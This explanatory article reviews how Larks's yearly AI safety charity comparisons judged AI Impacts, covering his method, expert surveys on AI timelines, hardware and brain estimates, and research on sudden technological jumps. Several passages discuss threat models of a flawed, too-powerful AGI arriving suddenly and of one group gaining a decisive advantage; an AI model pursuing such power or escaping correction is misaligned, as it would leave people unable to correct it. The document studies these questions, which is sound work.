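# How Larks's annual charity comparisons judged AI Impacts, 2016 to 2021

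## Who Larks is, how the reviews work and what AI Impacts does

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that studies when advanced AI might arrive and how suddenly. It focuses mostly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People in AI safety call this strategy research, which covers when and how such systems will come and what to do about them, as opposed to the technical work of making them safe. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded the group in 2014. In the years covered here it was a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in the same city. MIRI administered its finances, but AI Impacts raised its own money. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts, estimated how much computing hardware the world has, and searched the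 history of technology for sudden jumps. It publishes much of this work as reference pages on its website. The group had two part-time employees in 2018 and one or two people for most of 2021, and its spending over the period peaked at $316,000 in 2019.

Larks is the pseudonym of a donor with a background in professional investment. At the end of each year from 2016 to 2021, he published a long review of the organisations working on AI safety to help other donors choose between them. The reviews appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good), and on LessWrong, a related site with a strong interest in AI. Each review had a section on AI Impacts. Larks added the 2016 section on 14 December, after the rest of that review was online.

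### What the reviews were for

In 2016 a donor worried about AI could find assessments of single organisations but no comparison between them. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, had reviewed MIRI at length without comparing it to any alternative. Owen Cotton-Barratt had publicly explained why he was giving to MIRI, but he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and could hardly have donated to his own employer, so his choice was little evidence of which of the two was better. Larks set out to compare the organisations, and likened the job to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, or a securities analyst looking at possible investments. *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* still described the job in the same terms three editions later.

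Larks recognised that both comparisons break down because nobody can measure how much a paper lowers the risk from AI, whereas GiveWell can estimate the years of life a charity adds and an analyst can look at profits. Larks instead read a year's research, judged its worth, and compared that judgement with what the organisation had spent. (A "year" ran from December to November, since the reviews came out before December's papers did.) This gives a rough idea of average cost-effectiveness, the value of all the work divided by all the money. A donor wants the marginal figure, the value of the next dollar, so Larks then looked for reasons why the next dollar might do better or worse than average.

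In the 2017 review, Larks weighed charities' output against their resources without a scoring formula. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that Larks often compared with AI Impacts, had spent about $117,000 that year, while MIRI had spent roughly $1.9 million. Larks thought GCRI's budget was shockingly low for the amount it produced, and this counted heavily in its favour. In a passage that Giving Compass, an advice site for donors, later excerpted, Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and to relying on judgement instead.

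The reviews were read by donors and by people who wanted to follow the research. One commenter on *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* had been debating where to donate, while another valued it as an overview of what MIRI and FHI had published. Later editions did more to help readers who wanted an overview. By 2020 Larks was tagging every paper by topic and advising people not to read the review from start to finish.

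### Rules that shaped the verdicts

Larks counted published research and mostly ignored outreach, partly because interest in AI safety was growing fast and an outsider could not tell whose talks or meetings deserved credit for this. Larks also believed that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, that good technical work did this best, and that campaigns aimed at the general public were probably harmful on balance.

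In 2016 the rule excluded blog posts, and AI Impacts put most of its findings on web pages, so Larks complained that it lacked a strong record of publishing. A year later MIRI described a series of posts on its research forum as a major achievement of 2017, and Larks declined to assess them until they became papers. The rule had loosened by 2018. All four pieces Larks assessed under AI Impacts that year were pages on its own website, and he treated them as finished work. Some of the apparent growth in AI Impacts' output between the early and later reviews may come from this change in what Larks counted.

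For papers with authors from several institutions, Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's institution, reasoning that in most academic fields the first author does most of the work. This helped AI Impacts in 2017, when its largest project was a survey paper with Grace as first author and co-authors from elsewhere, including FHI.

The reviews judged organisations rather than individual researchers. In 2016 Larks defended this as a way to keep organisations accountable, adding that if only the researchers' skill mattered, it would make little difference which group employed them. By 2020 he was arguing against a habit he saw among San Francisco Bay Area funders of looking for one brilliant person to back. He feared that this rewarded skilled talkers and friends of the funder, and he trusted past results more. As a concession, he began asking each organisation who had joined or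 left, though he found them much more willing to announce arrivals than departures. The distinction between group and person is small for AI Impacts anyway, since Grace herself wrote three of the pieces Larks described in its 2021 section.

Larks judged organisations by their past output and accepted that this favours older ones. In Larks's view, a new group's value lies in the future, so its money should come from people who know it well. Once it has results that strangers can check, it can turn to a wider and less expert public. Larks based this model on start-ups that grow into listed companies. AI Impacts was two years old at the first review and seven at the last, so it always had a record to judge, though a short one at first.

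Larks also believed that very small organisations scale worse than large ones, because they start with few people to coordinate and founders willing to work hard for little or no pay, and they lose these advantages as they grow. A very small group can therefore have a high output per dollar but get much less from the next dollar, spent on a new employee. Larks raised this worry about both AI Impacts and GCRI in 2018, when each wanted to expand. The worry is plausible, but Larks offered it as an impression and gave no figures on groups that had grown.

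From 2018, Larks also said he mildly preferred projects outside the Bay Area, which he considered too expensive and already over-favoured by funders. AI Impacts was in Berkeley, which he called the worst choice for a centre of the field.

### Runway

Besides output and budget, each review looked at how long an organisation could keep going on the money it had. This is its runway, and Larks used it as a measure of urgency. The 2018 review gave a formula:

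runway in years = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

For example, a group might hold $500,000, plan to spend $600,000 next year, and have firm promises of $200,000 a year from a funder. It would have to find the other $400,000 a year itself, so its runway would be 1.25 years, or fifteen months. The 2020 and 2021 reviews divided cash and grants by the whole budget, without first subtracting the promised funding. By that method, the same $500,000 would last ten months. Runways from different editions are therefore not strictly comparable. Larks also warned that the figures were only suggestive, since some organisations were far more open about their money than others.

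Larks wanted charities to have adequate but not large reserves, because unspent money isn't yet funding any work and a charity with large reserves has less need to convince donors that it deserves support. In 2018 he gave little weight to appeals from groups that already had a year of expenses in reserve; by 2020 his threshold was about eighteen months. He reasoned that if donors insist on smaller reserves than a cautious charity wants, the charity will spend more slowly to make its money last. Donors will then conclude that it needs even less, and the cycle will repeat until the charity has no budget and its money has gone to groups that turn donations into research faster, which Larks considered a good outcome.

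The formula divides by next year's planned budget, so a group that plans to grow looks poorer than an otherwise identical group that doesn't. This mattered a good deal for AI Impacts, which planned steep growth in both 2018 and 2021. In 2018, Larks pointed out that the organization's money would last a bit over a year at its planned rate of spending, or many years at its current rate.

### The discount on strategy research

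The change in Larks's method most relevant to AI Impacts came in 2018, when he began generally giving less value to strategy pieces. He had a simple model of how AI safety might succeed, which he called the research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts new people, and solve some of them, which brings prestige and attracts more people, and then the cycle repeats. Larks said that strategy pieces had no place in this cycle. He had found them helpful in earlier years, but fewer of them now changed his views. He made an exception for comparisons between technical approaches to safety, which AI Impacts did not specialise in.

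By 2020 he had added a second reason. He suspected that people who were interested in the field, or technically involved in it, would write strategy research even if donors didn't pay an organisation for it. He also admitted that, as a non-expert, he found wordy pieces much easier to evaluate than technical ones, even though he considered the technical ones much more valuable.

The longest response came from Alex Flint, who had checked drafts of the 2016 and 2017 reviews. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Flint rejected the flywheel outright. He argued that more papers and researchers create noise that most people cannot ignore, which makes it harder to do the deep work that advances understanding. He agreed with Larks about strategy research, saying that good work existed but that he rarely read any that advanced the field.

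A commenter disagreed, arguing that strategy research can provide an overview of the field that is harder to get while exploring it. Flint agreed that such research was important, and called early work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, extremely useful. But he said that most of the strategy research he read did not enlighten him, whereas technical write-ups fairly often did. He attributed this to how hard it is to do useful strategy research.

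Both sides agreed that the best strategy work is worth having, but they disagreed about whether typical strategy work is. Nobody in the exchange discussed AI Impacts, and the complaint only partly fits its work. Larks's test was whether a piece changed his mind, and he read more of this literature than almost anyone. A page of data that confirms what a well-read person already suspected fails that test, but it may still be useful to someone who needs the number. The claim that such work would appear anyway has better support. In 2018 two OpenAI researchers published an influential analysis of the computing power behind major AI results, and AI Impacts' own piece on the subject that year was a guest post by Ryan Carey, who worked at FHI. But people seem less likely to survey hundreds of AI researchers as a hobby.

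Larks did not apply the discount automatically. In the same 2018 review, he described a page by Grace on whether AGI would arrive abruptly as important, clear and generally convincing.

### Friends, conflicts and a cipher

Larks had social ties to many of the organisations he reviewed. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI under its earlier name and had once applied for a job at FHI. In 2017 he disclosed that he had personal friends at AI Impacts, MIRI and several other organisations, but none at GCRI. He suggested that readers worried about bias give GCRI extra weight, though he also had less first-hand knowledge of it. This matters here because he so often judged AI Impacts by comparing it with GCRI. In 2017 and 2018 he reported no financial ties beyond being a donor. He showed AI Impacts a draft of its section before publication in 2017, 2018 and 2021, as he did with most of the groups.

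In 2016, Larks called the conflict-of-interest disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI "painful to read", because he thought analysts should not share a house with the people they assess. By 2021, he said he had accumulated many conflicts of his own and that another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing all of them. Readers should therefore assume that he might be conflicted about any organisation in that year's review, including AI Impacts. They can't tell whether his verdict on AI Impacts deserves more suspicion than the others.

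To avoid unduly influencing readers, Larks ended the 2016 review with his own donation decision written in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. Anyone can decode it in seconds, but it kept people from glancing at his answer before they had thought about the evidence. He was still doing this in 2021, when he also asked the organisations which group other than themselves they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to many small AI safety projects, was by far the most common answer.

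### Why the series stopped

By the last edition, the field had grown and Larks had less time, more of which went on collecting scattered information than on analysing it. He advertised for a research assistant to help with the next edition, but that edition never appeared.

Larks explained why in a later comment on the EA Forum. The reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", and he had never been sure how many people they helped. They got plenty of upvotes, but so did posts that took much less effort, and he had few other ways to judge. Someone from the funding platform Manifund offered to discuss paying for reviews of 2022 and 2023, and another reader asked whether any donors had said they benefited. Larks answered that some had, occasionally years afterwards and generally without giving a figure. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company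 DeepMind, but Larks heard about it only long afterwards and did not know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

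## Verdicts on the expert surveys and hardware estimates

In 2016 Larks praised AI Impacts for estimating how many human minds the world's computers could run, and for finding a mistake in a paper on expert forecasts of AI. In later years AI Impacts ran a large survey of AI researchers and made several more estimates of hardware and the brain.

### Minds on the world's hardware

Larks wrote in 2016 that an AI Impacts article had surprised him by arguing that all the world's computers could support only a fairly small number of ems, which are human brains emulated in software. The description fits *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016), which describes a scenario where someone seizes every computer on Earth and uses them to run AI about as efficient as the human brain.

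The arithmetic appears in AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, which measures computing power in FLOPS, the number of basic arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. The world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015, and the cheapest hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOPS, so the year's spending bought at most 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPS. If hardware lasts three years, the total stock was about three times that. After checking this against an inventory of the world's computers in 2007, AI Impacts settled on a range of 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹. The median published estimate for a human brain was 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Dividing the world's total by that estimate gives 200 to 1,500 minds, which Grace compared to the staff of a company that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages.

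Larks said this result would make him much more confident about humanity's prospects if ems arrived soon, because a small first population would give everyone else time to adapt. But the result depends almost entirely on how much computing power is needed to emulate a brain. Published estimates ran from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, and at the low end the same hardware could run 50 million minds. Later work has favoured lower figures. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* includes an estimate by Eric Drexler of less than 10¹⁵. A 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ would be enough to match what the brain does. At 10¹⁵, the hardware of 2015 could have run 200,000 to 1.5 million minds, a thousand times as many as in the estimate that reassured Larks.

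The hardware estimates have aged badly too. AI Impacts now warns readers that its page is out of date and may have been wrong even for 2015. Grace's main projection assumed that the world's computing capacity would grow by at most 25% a year, or tenfold every ten years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the capacity of AI chips alone has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or tenfold in under two years. The comfort Larks took from the estimates was explicitly about ems arriving soon, and it faded quickly. Grace had called the projections sketchy and probably inaccurate, and had asked people to think further before basing a decision on them.

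### The missing column of experts

The other piece was about whether AI experts have special knowledge of when AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had collected 95 predictions and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert.

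It did have a column for how each person made their prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which meant either an expert relying on intuition or a non-expert relying on experts. That label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matched the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. The comparison had therefore counted experts who gave reasons for their predictions as non-experts. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

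Armstrong then sorted the predictions properly and found that 54% of those from people working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers, 47% from futurists and 13% from everyone else. He called the data incredibly sparse. The groups look different, but these figures don't show which is more accurate.

Larks wrote that the error significantly undermined the paper's conclusion that experts and non-experts did not differ, and he was right about that. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but maintained that AI experts are poor forecasters of when AI will arrive. He still had other evidence: experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise is hard to develop in this field.

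### The 2017 survey

Grace published the correction on 17 May 2016, two weeks after she and her colleagues began collecting forecasts from AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), they contacted all 1,634 researchers who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. Larks called this survey AI Impacts' main achievement of 2017.

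The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, such as a 10% chance within 15 years and a 50% chance within 40. The team fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve showed a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

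Other respondents answered a very similar question about the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 77 years apart.

Larks picked out the finding that Asian researchers expected human-level AI much sooner than North Americans did, in 30 years rather than 74. The gap between China and the United States was slightly wider. Grace and colleagues classified people by where they had been undergraduates, and many of the Asian group had since moved abroad. The gap persisted when the team controlled for gender, citations and seniority. It almost disappeared on a nearer and more concrete question, with both groups expecting that machines could replace truck drivers in between ten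 and eleven years.

### What researchers thought about risk

Larks summarized the survey as showing that most researchers found the argument for catastrophic risk somewhat plausible but doubted that anything useful could be done about it in the short term. The first half of that summary is fair. The survey included part of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% of respondents thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, though only 5% considered that problem among the most important in the field.

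The data do not fully support the second half. Some 63% said that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, but someone can rank the work lower and still think it useful. Respondents also did not regard the problem as unusually hard, with 42% rating it about as hard as other problems, 33% harder and 26% easier. On a separate question about AI safety research in general, 48% wanted society to give it more priority and only 12% wanted less.

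Larks thought the survey was useful for giving dates to people whose decisions depend on how much time is left, and for showing that concern about AI risk was a respectable, mainstream position. The answers on risk support the second use well, even after correcting his summary. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, which is high for people assessing their own field. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, also noted that the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

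### The forecasts against what happened

The dates have been less accurate, most obviously in mathematics. The survey asked about 32 milestones, two of them in mathematics. One was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a famously hard contest for undergraduates. The 45 people who answered gave this a 50% chance by about 2050. The other was to routinely and autonomously prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today, including generating the theorems to prove". The 31 people who answered this question gave a date of about 2059.

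By the end of 2026, AI had gone far beyond competition problems. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) presented a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem in analysis since 1991. That month the company also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The Putnam milestone can hardly still be out of reach, some 24 years before the survey's date.

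For the research milestone, the theorems are certainly good enough for top journals, and they no longer look like isolated successes. djbinder (December 2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. But the definition also requires AI to work autonomously and to come up with the theorems itself. People had posed these famous conjectures, and in at least one case a mathematician guided the work. Radar Digital (December 2026), in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...*, described a team of AI agents directed by Carlo Pagano. These proofs therefore don't settle whether AI has met the milestone on a strict reading, though judged by the difficulty of the theorems alone, the survey's date was more than thirty years late.

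A forecast that gives a 50% chance by a certain date leaves room for an earlier arrival, so one early result can't refute it. Respondents also erred in the other direction. They gave AI a 50% chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but researchers surveyed in 2023 still placed this in the future. Someone planning around the 2016 dates would have expected robots too early and AI that could do mathematicians' work far too late.

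AI's progress in mathematics continued to surprise forecasters well after 2016. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute has collected since June 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and it did so in 2026. These problems are famous open questions in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

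### How the dates moved

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), published in a journal in 2025, reports both sets of results.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
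| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change. It seems more likely that researchers revised their views after seeing what the new systems could do. If so, the surveys are more useful as a record of what experts have just learned than as advance warning.

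Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 individual tasks from 2016. Respondents in the later surveys expected AI to take longer to achieve 15 of them than the 2016 respondents had. In every survey, Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than North Americans did.

Grace said in October 2025 that AI Impacts had run another survey in 2024 and would publish the results soon. The results had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026.

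### Wording and who responds

The most serious weakness of the surveys is how much the answers depend on the wording. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, such as 20. Both are ways of asking for the same forecast, but in 2023 the first wording put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The gap between answers to the questions about tasks and those about occupations was larger, at about 70 years.

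Grace and colleagues reported these problems openly. In 2017 they averaged the answers from the two ways of asking, because earlier research didn't clearly show which was more accurate. In the later paper they wrote that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, and that their predictions should not be treated as a reliable guide. That is a reasonable defence of running the surveys, but it weakens Larks's case for using them as a source of dates, since the choice of question can shift the answer further than seven years of progress in AI did.

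Another worry is that people already concerned about AI may be more likely to respond. In 2016 the team kept the survey short, paid people to take part and left its subject out of the invitation. Compared with a random sample of people who hadn't replied, respondents had fewer citations and had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years against 11.1. Neither seniority nor citations predicted when someone expected high-level machine intelligence, so these differences probably did little to distort the forecast dates.

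Similar citation counts are weaker reassurance about the answers on risk, since two equally cited researchers can differ completely in how worried they are. Grace replied to the self-selection criticism in 2025, arguing that the vague invitations limited the problem and that only a small fraction of respondents worked on AI safety, though she accepted that some bias might remain. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Self-selection would have to be very strong to produce those figures if few researchers held that view.

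### Hardware and brains in 2018

The 2018 review covered three AI Impacts pieces on hardware and the brain. By then Larks was giving less credit to strategy research in general, and he mostly summarised these pieces without saying how valuable he found them.

Ryan Carey's guest post, *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, started from OpenAI's finding that the computing power used in the largest AI projects was doubling every three or four months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Hardware was getting cheaper far more slowly, so most of the growth had to come from higher spending. At that pace, the cost of a $10 million project would rise to close to $100 billion in about four years. Carey concluded that the trend would have to end within three and a half to ten years, and Larks took this to mean that one driver of AI progress would slow down. Epoch AI has measured 3.3-fold annual growth since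 2022, which is well below the old pace and fits Carey's argument, but its figure covers all AI chips, while he was writing about the largest single projects.

McCaslin's piece measured the brain's wiring. According to AI Impacts, about 850,000 kilometres of nerve fibre connect the brain's 86 billion neurons, and roughly 80% of that length is in short, local connections. Larks found the motivation "a little unclear" but guessed that the point was to measure how much of the brain moves information, which people overlook when they count only calculations.

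He probably guessed correctly. AI Impacts had already argued in *Brain performance in TEPS* that communication was an important and neglected part of the cost of matching a brain. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how quickly a computer can pass information across a large network. AI Impacts estimated the brain's TEPS and converted the result to about 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, using the ratio between the two measures in ordinary computers. It had not checked whether that ratio holds for brains.

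Grace used this range in AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), which estimates when a computer as powerful as a brain will cost no more than a human worker. She priced the worker at $100 an hour, around the clock for three years, or about $2.6 million. The remaining time is then

T = log(H ÷ C) ÷ log(R)

where H is the computing power per dollar needed to match a human, C is what a dollar bought in 2017, and R is the factor by which that improves each year. With improvement of 16% a year, the slow end of her range, T came out anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. She then repeated the calculation with full probability distributions, including a much wider range for the brain. Her final estimate was a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

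Larks reported this split and noted that it rested largely on earlier work, but did not say whether it had changed his mind. Grace reasoned from the split that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level hardware. There was a fair chance that such hardware already existed, but human-level AI did not, which Grace took as some evidence that software mattered too.

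The split is also very sensitive to the brain estimate. With Drexler's ceiling of 10¹⁵ FLOPS, matching a human would take about 4 × 10⁸ FLOPS per dollar. Grace's range for cheap hardware in 2017 was 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁰, so if Drexler's ceiling is used, human-level hardware had almost certainly arrived before Larks reviewed her estimate.

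## Verdicts on the research into sudden technological jumps

AI Impacts also studied whether AGI will arrive gradually or in a sudden leap. With gradual progress, people would see weaker versions of a dangerous system first and could learn from how those versions failed. After a leap, the first system with a serious flaw might already be too powerful to correct, and its builder might be far ahead of every rival. Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that planning for one group to gain a decisive advantage makes sense mainly if a large leap is likely. One reason to expect a leap is that algorithms don't need factories, as a Future of Life Institute profile of Grace noted, so a lucky idea could in principle transform the field very quickly.

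AI Impacts looked for surprising jumps in progress, which are different from fast progress. The AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French research centre, treats speed and continuity as separate questions, since rapid progress can follow a predictable curve and slow progress can include a surprise.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. A researcher collects the record performances for some technology, decides which stretch of its history best represents the recent trend, and works out the average progress per year over that stretch. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the size of a jump is then

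jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years between the two records)

If the trend grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the records.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when very cold, are a good example of a sudden jump. The first, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and worked below 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a record of 35 kelvin in 1986, an average rise of about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, which put the record about 140 years ahead of the trend.

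AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years, calls those of 10 to 100 years moderate, and calls anything bigger large. A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that it clearly breaks with an established trend, because a noisy or patchy record can make an unsurprising change look like a big jump.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend used to measure it. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's Victorian steamship, the *Great Eastern*, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing by a steady percentage, it was about 400 years early. But the sizes of Royal Navy ships fit an accelerating curve better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

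### The eleven arguments in the 2018 review

In 2018 Larks reviewed Grace's list of eleven arguments for expecting a jump around AGI. Two of them start from evolution. One is that humans are vastly more successful than their closest relatives, although little evolutionary time separates them, so a small improvement near human level might bring a huge gain in ability. The other is that if bigger brains explain the difference, more hardware might bring a similar gain for AI. Grace replied that evolution was not selecting for most of what humans are now good at, and that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. Developers would also probably be using a lot of hardware well before AGI, which leaves less room for a sudden gain.

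A third argument is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each step makes the next one faster. Grace answered that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything else, though she said good quantitative models could change her mind. A fourth is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, which someone could discover all at once. She replied that people have invented many simple things, but jumps are still rare.

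Two more arguments are that developers with one AGI can run many copies of it, and that they would already own the hardware to do so, because finding and training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Grace pointed out that this is true of most software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse.

Four arguments involve thresholds:

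- AGI might begin at a high level on some measure where nobody had made progress before.
- A machine that must match people at every part of a job before replacing them would by then be far better at some parts.
- A small technical gain can have a large practical effect, as when a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island.
- Moving from slightly worse than humans to slightly better might be worth a great deal in a world that humans dominate.

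Grace's main reply was that an important new ability should improve some broader measure, such as profit, on which older technologies had already made progress. Machines can usually take over part of a job first, and human skill varies so much that there is no single human level for machines to pass. People also spend more to reach a valuable threshold, so higher costs absorb some of the gain. The last of the eleven arguments was that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board games, might itself have been a jump, which AI Impacts had not investigated.

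Larks was generally convinced by the piece and thought it was important because it suggested that people would have more time to see AGI coming. Larks also thought its approach might persuade sceptics. The claim about warning time goes a little too far, because a smooth trend gives little warning if it is steep or if nobody is measuring the right thing.

Larks also noticed the weakest part of the case, which was the evidence that jumps are rare. Many of Grace's replies rely on the premise that if some feature of AGI caused jumps, other technologies with that feature would have jumped too, and they rarely have. In 2018 the evidence for this was an unfinished search that had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. AI Impacts was publishing examples such as the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, but Larks wanted to know how many cases it had examined and found not to be jumps, since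 that number was needed to judge whether five was a lot.

### A quieter year in 2019

Grace told Larks that most of the group's 2019 work was not yet public. Even so, Larks wrote in that year's review that the earlier work on the rarity of jumps seemed to have been "relatively influential", a phrase he repeated in 2020 and 2021. He therefore first made this judgment about the 2018 arguments and the early cases, before the main historical study came out.

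Of the five pieces Larks described in 2019, the most relevant here was about economic growth, which AI Impacts found had historically sped up as population grew. If that pattern continued, growth would become infinite about 200 years after reaching 1% a year. Larks found this very interesting because it contradicted something he had suggested. It also shows that change can become extreme without a sudden jump.

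He was less impressed by an interview with Ernie Davis, a computer scientist sceptical of AI risk. He thought it identified the main disagreement, how much power superior intelligence brings, but didn't explore it. He described a list of arguments that current methods won't lead to AGI as mostly things AI might still need. He also mentioned a chart of attendance at AI conferences. The fifth piece, on the video game StarCraft, convinced him that AI had not yet beaten humans on equal terms.

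### The ten large jumps

Grace's full study, *Discontinuous progress in history*, came out in April 2020 and reported ten events that were both large and robust. The sizes below come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated at the same time.

| Event | What improved | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
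| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
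| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Larks called the post a very pleasant read and its research extensive. He mistakenly said that one of the ten examples came from computing. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more. Larks also reported that many jumps occurred when a technology became just good enough in some other respect. Grace had seen this with aeroplanes and missiles but left open whether it was common.

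The study includes the number Larks asked for in 2018. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 18 had no jump of ten years or more. Twelve, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump.

The research can't show how common jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped. It gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and had not examined, or had not finished examining, about fifty of them. The availability of data also affected which trends it included. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound for similar trends, which seems right, although it studied some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps in them.

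*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, offers a rough comparison. It looked at 50 technologies and found a "big" jump in 12 of them. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, as the post assumed, the share would be 8% instead of 32%. The assumption is a guess, but the difference suggests how much the selection of cases might matter.

Grace also found that each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years on average, but that these jumps were big enough to supply about 14% of all the progress. Jumps therefore look rare to someone asking whether next year will bring one, but fairly common to someone asking whether a particular milestone will arrive as part of one. The 14% figure is too high to ignore, even if the selection of cases inflated it.

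Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". This change of mind had little effect. When AI Impacts updated its page on the eleven arguments six weeks later, it still described the base rate for all technologies as extremely low. Larks continued to say the work showed that jumps were relatively rare. One LessWrong reader who returned to the post about two years later was surprised by how many jumps there were, having remembered it as finding that they hardly ever happen.

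### Progress that only feels sudden

In 2020, Larks was most interested in two cases that did not count as jumps, AlexNet and computer chess. AlexNet was the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in labelling photographs and helped start the boom in deep learning. Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s. Both felt like turning points, so Larks asked whether future progress could "feel" discontinuous without showing up as a jump on a benchmark.

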